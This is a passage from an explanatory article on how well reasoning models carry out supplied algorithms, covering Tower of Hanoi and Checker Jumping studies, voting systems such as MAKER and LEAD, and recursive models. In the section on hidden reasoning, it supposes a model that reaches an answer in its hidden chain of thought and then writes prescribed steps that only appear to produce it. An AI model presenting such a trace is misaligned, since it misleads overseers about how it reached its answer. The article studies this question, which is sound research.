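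For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers then added the standard recursive algorithm, which solves a puzzle by calling itself on a smaller one. Slightly shortened, it is:

```
Solve(n, source, target, auxiliary):
  If n = 1, move the top disk from source to target and return.
  Solve(n-1, source, auxiliary, target)
  Move the top disk from source to target.
  Solve(n-1, auxiliary, target, source)
```

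The prompt included a note to keep track of the top disk on each peg. The last line began, "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", so using the algorithm was optional.

Supplying the algorithm hardly changed accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues find this striking because carrying out a given solution should take far less computation than finding one. They conclude that reasoning models are limited in following logical steps as well as in planning. With 25 answers per size, chance could produce a difference of up to about 28 percentage points at any one size, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit. It would probably have detected a gain as large as the one Codex showed on long addition.

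One objection is that the models could already write the algorithm, so the pseudocode gave them no new information and one would expect no improvement. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply published the same month, Lawsen (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, although he ran only a few trials.

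Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection in the revised paper by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which they consider less familiar, and supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But the algorithm they supplied is a backtracking search, which goes along the row, tries every move of every checker, and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move is right. In the second-smallest puzzle, with two checkers of each colour, trying the moves in the listed order leads to six wrong moves before the eight-move solution appears. The pseudocode also calls a function, TryMove, without defining it. Read literally, the main loop ignores TryMove's return value and finishes by reporting that there is no solution. A model given this text still has to find the solution, so the Checker Jumping result is poor evidence about whether models can follow a prescribed path.

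### Limits on output length

Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the models failed because the answers were too long. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. He concedes that most models failed before nine disks. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, well short of the limit.

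He therefore suggests that models decide to stop early. One output, posted by a Twitter user, cut the list short with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". Early stopping surely happens sometimes, but it would leave a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves near the start. With eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023.

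In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the length explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi in stages, giving it the current position each time and asking for only the next few moves. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, trouble began at four disks, and the copies often went back and forth through legal moves without making progress.

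Given these results, output length is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for Gemini. The results are less informative about whether models can carry out an algorithm, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused the original puzzle prompts with minor changes and don't describe supplying a procedure. Working in stages also means the model has to work out at every restart which step of a recursive procedure it has reached, because the position of the disks doesn't record this. And the stages shorten each answer but not the whole solution, so a mistake in any stage still makes the solution fail.

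Lawsen's criticism of another original puzzle, River Crossing, held up better. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues first included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. They have since dropped those versions, and point out that most models already failed at three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. Evidently, the number of moves is not an obstacle in itself when the pattern is easy to continue.

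### Errors that add up

Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If the error rate per move is constant, adding a disk therefore roughly squares the success rate, so accuracy will fall sharply as disks are added even though the model is no more likely to get any single move wrong.

In the published results, for example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so an 18.2% success rate requires 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy would give success rates of 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all of 25 puzzles about four times in ten. The "collapse" between seven and nine disks is therefore roughly what accumulating per-move errors would produce.

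Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random token sampling causes the failures. When they ran R1 at temperature 0, it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This rules out sampling as the main cause but doesn't rule out accumulated errors, since a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

They also find it inconsistent that models sometimes fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with ten. The comparison is fair, because the shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, which takes 1,023 moves. But chance could easily produce this pattern. At an error rate of 1% per move, about 40% of runs would fail within 50 moves and 37% would get past 100.

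A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, though. At R1's implied accuracy, the first mistake in a failed eight-disk run should come around move 93 on average, later than the 40 or 50 reported. The comparison is rough because the reported positions describe several models, but it suggests that large puzzles cause trouble from the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning once puzzles passed a certain size, even though careful execution would need more.

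Pushkin and Abbé (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LEAD*, which examines individual steps in newer models. They supplied the optimal strategy for both puzzles and asked for the new position after every move, so they could distinguish choosing the wrong move from recording its result wrongly. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves. Errors were rare and spread fairly evenly across steps, with a rate of at most 8% on any step in puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it mostly chose the right move and then miscopied the board.

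The miscopying happened in long blocks of one colour. In Pushkin and Abbé's examples, o4-mini left out a red checker and GPT-5.2 added a blue one. In large puzzles, a few such steps went wrong more than half the time, while most almost never did. This pattern fits neither a constant error rate nor a general inability to follow logical steps. The errors resemble GPT-3's difficulty with repeated digits in 2022. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker its own number, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they didn't test this.

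The original conclusion about logical steps therefore seems too broad. It is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's run of more than 2,000 correct additions in a single turn in 2025. A narrower version still holds, which is that knowing an algorithm does not make a reasoning model reliable at carrying it out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) likewise attributes failure on Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound as the solution grows. The study covers nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

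### Pseudocode and worked traces

The prompt that Shojaee and colleagues tested is very different from an algorithmic prompt because it states the procedure without showing it running. Its only example lists the seven moves for three disks, without the positions in between. The recursive calls are the hardest part to follow. With eight disks, the model makes 127 moves to clear the seven smaller disks before it returns to the first call and moves the largest one. Unless it has written down the remaining steps, it must work them out from text 127 moves back.

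A worked trace in the style of Zhou and colleagues could keep this information at hand. For three disks on peg 0, it might begin like this:

```
Pegs: 0=[3,2,1], 1=[], 2=[]. To do: Solve(3,0,2,1).
The first item has n=3, so replace it with three items.
To do: Solve(2,0,1,2); move 0 to 2; Solve(2,1,2,0).
The first item has n=2, so replace it with three items.
To do: Solve(1,0,2,1); move 0 to 1; Solve(1,2,1,0); move 0 to 2; Solve(2,1,2,0).
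The first item has n=1. The top disk on peg 0 is 1. Move it to peg 2.
Pegs: 0=[3,2], 1=[], 2=[1].
```

The next thing to do is always the first item on the list, just as the next digit is always the last one in the addition prompt. The drawback is that the trace gets long. For 12 disks, copying the pegs after every move means writing about 49,000 disk numbers, not counting words or to-do lists. That wouldn't fit in 64,000 tokens, so the output limit that Lawsen blamed for the original failures would become a real constraint.

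No study published by October 2026 appears to have given reasoning models a full algorithmic prompt for either puzzle and compared it with pseudocode or with no procedure, but several have tested parts of such a prompt. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave two models the current position but not the algorithm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, while a program blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

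| Study | Procedure in the prompt | Position after each move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Recursive pseudocode, or a search for Checker Jumping | Not required in the answer | Little change from no procedure |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | None described | Supplied at the start of each stage | Failure from about eight disks |
| Su and colleagues | None described | Supplied after every move | Earlier failure than in one pass |
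| Pushkin and Abbé | Optimal strategy | Written by the model | No comparison without the strategy |

Pushkin and Abbé's Checker Jumping prompt comes closest to an algorithmic prompt. It lists the kinds of position that make the puzzle unsolvable and tells the model to avoid moves that lead to them. It then breaks the choice of a move into small checks, such as finding the empty cell and looking at the checkers beside it. With this prompt and a separate call for each move, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, which take 143 moves. The models of early 2025 had broken down at 24 moves with the search pseudocode. But the model, the procedure and the use of separate calls all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the better procedure alone.

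### Hidden reasoning and visible steps

Codex wrote out only the intermediate steps that the prompt prescribed. A reasoning model also produces a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, and a prompt may control the visible answer without controlling that chain of thought.

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues measured this difference in *ReasonIF* (October 2025). They paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with simple rules about form, such as writing in JSON (a structured data format), using only capital letters or staying under a word limit. The rule applied to the chain of thought in one condition and to an explanation the model had to write in its visible answer in the other. A program checked compliance in nearly all cases.

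The six open models followed the rule in 15.6% of their chains of thought and 57.3% of their visible explanations. Qwen3-235B did best, with 25.0% and 78.7%. No model ever kept to JSON or capital letters in its chain of thought, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its visible explanations. The models followed rules about language much more often, and DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the prompt asked for.

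Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. After Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on chains of thought that obeyed such rules, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance rose to 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

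Models also complied less on harder sets of questions. Compliance and accuracy were positively correlated for every model, with correlations ranging from 0.387 to 0.863. But each correlation is based on only five sets of questions, so this finding is much less certain than the gap between hidden and visible reasoning.

These rules concern only the form of the reasoning, so a model might ignore a demand for capital letters and still adopt a procedure that makes a problem easier, as R1 may have done with the prescribed addition method. Nobody has measured how often reasoning models carry out a supplied algorithm in their hidden reasoning on these puzzles. One discouraging sign is Lawsen's observation that, on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, models generally didn't write out each position as they reasoned but went straight to the final list of moves.

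The gap also means that a neat visible trace doesn't prove the model used the prescribed algorithm to find the answer. Suppose an algorithmic prompt asks for 628 + 795 column by column. A reasoning model could first calculate 628 + 800 - 5 = 1423 in its chain of thought, then write out the digits, carries and partial answers that the prompt prescribes. It would appear to follow the algorithm perfectly, even though it had the answer before it wrote any of the prescribed steps.

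Kwon and colleagues didn't check whether the visible explanations matched the calculations before them, so their results allow for this but don't show that it happens. If it does, it would weaken one of the checks that worked for Codex, which never reached a right answer after a wrong step. A reasoning model that already has the answer could write steps that match it without relying on them.

An experimenter could test whether the model uses a carry in the visible trace by changing it, but would also have to remove the earlier chain of thought, which may already contain the answer. Researchers can do this with open models. Kwon and colleagues excluded the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because, as of October 2025, the companies' interfaces didn't provide the reasoning traces they needed.

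## Combining algorithms and splitting long runs

An algorithmic prompt usually contains one procedure, which the model carries out in a single run. Some tasks need several procedures, or more steps than a model can write without a mistake. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues put more than one algorithm in a prompt for Codex and split long runs into parts. Later researchers have taken this splitting much further.

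### Addition and subtraction in one prompt

The joint prompt has two worked examples of addition and four of subtraction. "Subtraction" here covers every question with a minus sign, such as -99 - 21 and -30 + 8002. The model has to read the signs and follow the matching procedure.

Unlike addition, subtraction also requires the model to compute every column and check the sign of the leftmost one before it borrows. In both 543 - 250 and 43 - 250, the last two columns come to -1 and 3. The leftmost column comes to 3 in the first problem and -2 in the second, so the answers are 293 and -207, and the same two column results become 93 in one answer and 07 in the other.

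Codex was almost as accurate on plain additions with the joint prompt as with the addition prompt. When Zhou and colleagues removed the joint prompt's two addition examples and kept its four subtraction examples, accuracy on subtraction fell significantly. It recovered when they added two more subtraction examples. They see this as a sign that similar algorithms help each other. The results suggest that an addition example helped about as much as another subtraction example, presumably because both procedures list, copy and remove digits in the same way. But the results don't show that the addition examples contributed anything that more subtraction examples couldn't.

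### Building on two-number addition

Zhou and colleagues then extended addition to two larger tasks. To add several numbers, the model adds the first two, adds the third to the result, and so on. To multiply 3 by 7, it writes 7 + 7 + 7 and adds them the same way. The prompt has two examples of adding two numbers, one of adding three, and one of turning a multiplication into an addition.

They tested this prompt on 1,000 questions with answers of 2 to 10 digits and compared it with two variants. The first variant rewrote the two-number additions to match the layout of the longer task, which made little difference. The second kept only the example of the new task, and accuracy was much lower. Codex evidently benefited from the two-number additions, although the second variant also had fewer worked sums overall.

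The combined prompt clearly beat few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, even though those prompts let Codex multiply directly instead of by repeated addition. But the comparison excludes questions whose algorithmic working didn't fit in the context window, so it doesn't cover the longest problems.

### Interference in word problems

Addition and subtraction are closely related, but solving a word problem takes very different reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took 108 addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their prompt had eight solved problems, two that worked out every sum with the full algorithm and six that gave each sum directly. A flag at the start of each solution marked its style, so the researchers could request either style by adding its flag to a new question.

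Codex solved far fewer problems with the flag for the algorithm than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Its accuracy hardly changed with the other flag, in an otherwise identical prompt. The drop therefore came from having to use the algorithm in the middle of a solution, not from merely having it in the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues call this interference. They suspect that the two skills conflict because informal reasoning draws on pretraining, while the algorithm makes the model follow rigid instructions. Long calculations also separate each step of the solution from the details of the story. Another possible cause is that only two examples showed reasoning in the algorithmic style, compared with six in the direct style.

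Accuracy fell less when Codex first wrote a plan of the whole solution, but it was still much lower than with a plan and no algorithm. The algorithm also could not help much on these problems, because their answers averaged only 2.4 digits.

### Sending sums to a second model

Zhou and colleagues used two copies of Codex with different prompts to keep the long addition steps out of the solution. The first copy solves the word problem in prose and puts markers around each sum. A program sends the marked sum to the second copy, whose prompt contains the addition algorithm, and passes only the answer back to the first copy. The first copy then continues without the digits and carries in its context.

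They tested this on 50 of the word problems, rewritten with larger numbers so that the answers had 3 to 12 digits:

| | Chain of thought alone | With calls to the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Problem set up correctly | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Sums calculated correctly | 61.9% | 98.4% |
| Final answer correct | 27.4% | 55.8% |

A final answer is right only if the set-up and every sum are right. With chain of thought alone, Codex got the right answer to about 39% of the problems it had set up correctly. This roughly fits two sums per problem, since 0.619 × 0.619 is about 0.38. With the calls, the share rose to 97%, which also fits two sums per problem. The gain in addition therefore far outweighed the loss in setting up problems. Without that loss, the final accuracy would have been about 68%.

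Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the markers, which the first copy must insert into ordinary sentences. It amounts to only six or seven problems, so it could be due to chance, whereas chance is an unlikely explanation for the doubling in final accuracy. (The percentages also don't match whole numbers of problems out of 50, so the actual count may have been slightly different.)

The same arrangement also worked for adding many numbers. The first copy needed only one example of the larger task, and accuracy on all the questions was comparable to the earlier accuracy on those that fitted in the context window.

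### Restarting from the last written step

A run of an algorithmic prompt can be interrupted because the model writes out the whole state at every step. After the first column of 628 + 795, for example, the remaining steps need only FN=[6,2], SN=[7,9], C[2]=1 and A=[3], so all earlier text can be discarded.

Zhou and colleagues used this when Codex ran out of room on the larger tasks. They kept only the last completed step, added it to the original prompt and question, and ran the model again. The second pass corrected a significant portion of the unfinished answers. Accuracy on these questions was still well below accuracy on the ones Codex finished in one pass, but they were also the longest questions, and some may have needed a third pass.

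### A million moves with voting

Restarts can also reduce mistakes, because they leave less old text in the context to confuse the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, restarted after every step of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system, MAKER, sends gpt-4.1-mini a new prompt with the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. This small OpenAI model, which doesn't write a long chain of thought first, returns the next move and the new position.

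The recursive algorithm is poorly suited to such restarts because the position of the disks doesn't show how far it has got. A standard alternative for an even number of disks is to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeat. To choose each move, the model needs only the current position and the previous move.

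Even with one error in 1,000 moves, a run this long would contain about a thousand errors. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer when it has three more votes than any other. Suppose each call is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

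```
1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)
```

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.99, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the success rate drops to 34%. A lead of four votes would raise it to 99%. The lead required for a given success rate grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and queries the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. Answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were correct only about 90% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for shorter ones.

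The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. In earlier tests, the error rate per move had stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

However, errors weren't fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong more often than the formula predicts. Discarding badly formatted answers made this less common. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

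Meyerson and colleagues also explain why each call should cover only one step. If a call covers m steps, a single mistake spoils the whole answer, so fewer answers are useful as votes. In their model, the cost grows by a factor of about 1/p^(m-1), where p is the chance of getting each step right. With p = 0.99, this is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. They don't count the saving from repeating the rules and strategy in fewer prompts, but it couldn't offset a factor of 23,000.

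### Moves that voting can't correct

Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the rest of the time, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer only 23% of the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rates were low enough for voting to work, but in large Checker Jumping puzzles it miscopied a few positions more than half the time.

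Pushkin and Abbé put the optimal strategy for each puzzle in the prompt and compared three ways of carrying it out. The model either wrote the whole solution at once, wrote as many moves as it could and then restarted from the position it had reached, or made one move per call. One move per call generally worked best, but GPT-5.2 did better on larger Checker Jumping puzzles when it could write several moves before restarting.

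Making one move per call leads to what they call a no-recovery bottleneck. If a position is wrong, the model can't tell from the next call, just as it can't spot earlier mistakes in a sorting prompt once the working is deleted. A single difficult move can also limit how many runs succeed. If the model gets one required move wrong 90% of the time, it can complete at most 10% of runs, however well it handles the other moves.

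Their method, LEAD, looks a few moves ahead when a move seems difficult. For a puzzle with n checkers of each colour, it works like this:

1. Ask for the next move n times. If all the answers agree, accept the move.
2. If they disagree, ask for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. If the sequence from the earlier position doesn't begin with the move already accepted, discard it and ask again.
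4. Count each sequence's answer for the current move as a vote. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one answer leads by three.

Starting a sequence before its hardest move can help a model get that move right. On a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when its eight-move sequence began there, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier.

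In the sequences that began one move earlier, the first move was also right 74% of the time. This suggests that GPT-5.2 nearly always got the hardest move right after a correct start, so discarding sequences with a wrong first move should leave mostly correct votes. This is a helpful form of self-conditioning, in which correct steps in the context make later steps more likely to be correct.

With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles with one call per move, 76% when Pushkin and Abbé added voting, and 100% with LEAD. With 12, the figures were 0%, 16% and 56%. They also removed parts of LEAD one at a time:

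| Version of LEAD, using o4-mini | 12 checkers of each colour | 13 checkers of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56% | 76% |
| Without looking beyond the current move | 32% | 28% |
| Without discarding inconsistent sequences | 64% | 52% |
| Without sequences from the earlier position | 4% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Starting from the earlier position clearly had the largest effect. The complete method also did better on the larger puzzle, which fits the finding that most of the difficulty comes from a few positions.

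With GPT-5.2, LEAD solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour, and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. For the largest size, Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of answers at the first step from 17 to 70, because all 17 too often agreed on the same wrong move. If a wrong answer comes up 90% of the time, 17 independent answers will all give it about 17% of the time, while 70 will do so less than once in a thousand.

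Achieving this reliability with LEAD took about 43.5 million tokens for each puzzle of the largest size, compared with 0.6 million for one unchecked call per move. Using several models might take fewer tokens, since different models tend to fail on different positions, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this. A program could also reject many of the typical copying mistakes, which add or remove a checker, by counting the cells on the board.

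### Models trained to call themselves

In MAKER and LEAD, a program decides where each call begins and ends. A recursive model learns to make that decision itself. When it reaches a subproblem, it writes the subproblem between special markers, and the software opens a new context that contains nothing else. The model solves the subproblem there, or divides it again, and only the answer goes back to the earlier context. In arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, a run might look roughly like this:

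```
add(square(double(2)), 1): call square(double(2))
    square(double(2)): call double(2)
        double(2) = 4. Return 4.
    square(4) = 6. Return 6.
add(6, 1) = 7. Return 7.
```

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that every computable problem has a recursive solution in which each subproblem needs exponentially less visible text than an ordinary run. They also prove that methods confined to a single sequence, such as summarizing earlier text, can't match this reduction. The proof shows that a suitable way to divide the problem exists, but a model still has to learn to find it.

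In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding text also changes what a model learns. They trained small six-layer models from scratch on expressions like the one above. An ordinary model learned from the complete record of each calculation, while a recursive model learned from the same calculations but saw only the current subproblem. The training records had up to 595 tokens.

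| Length of the record compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible answers, the ordinary model soon did no better than guessing. The recursive model did worse on the longest calculations because some of their subproblems were longer than any in training.

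Yang and colleagues suspected that the ordinary model was relying on misleading patterns in text it didn't need. To test this, they built training data in which a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. Both models solved every test problem in which the two still matched. When they no longer matched, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the misleading value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value while producing its final answer, still got 87.3% right.

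These results apply to models that learned to divide the work from correctly divided examples, so they don't show that a prompt could teach this. They are another reason, besides saving space, to keep irrelevant working out of the context.

### How much the outside program controls

All of these methods depend on ordinary software, but they leave different parts of the work to the model:

| Method | What the model does | What the program does |
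|---|---|---|
| Second pass | Carries out the steps and decides when to stop | Finds the last completed step and restarts the run |
| Calls to a second copy | Sets up the problem, marks the sums and adds | Passes sums and answers between the copies |
| MAKER | Gives one move and the new position per call | Runs the loop, stores the position, counts votes and rejects suspicious answers |
| LEAD | Gives single moves and eight-move sequences | Runs the loop, stores the position, counts votes and decides when to look ahead |
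| Recursive model | Carries out the steps and decides when to call and return | Opens and closes contexts |

MAKER's program controls how many moves to request, so gpt-4.1-mini never has to recognise that the puzzle is complete. Nor does it have to find its place in a long text or keep hundreds of earlier moves in order. These are among the tasks that cause models to fail in long runs. MAKER's success therefore shows that a model and a program can carry out a million steps together, but it is little evidence of how far the model could get alone.

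Every correct move still comes from the model, because the voting procedure only compares answers and doesn't require the rules of the Tower of Hanoi. The same program could manage a different task if someone supplied a suitable prompt and a way to read the answers.

Meyerson and colleagues had a complete strategy, a natural definition of a step and a known correct answer for every move, which let them measure error rates before the full run. These may be hard to supply for other tasks. Many tasks for which a language model would be more useful than a short program lack a known strategy or correct answers to check against.

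Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether all important problems can be divided into such small steps. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to split each problem and vote on the proposals. The model would then do some of the work that a person did for the Tower of Hanoi, but so far they describe the results only as promising.
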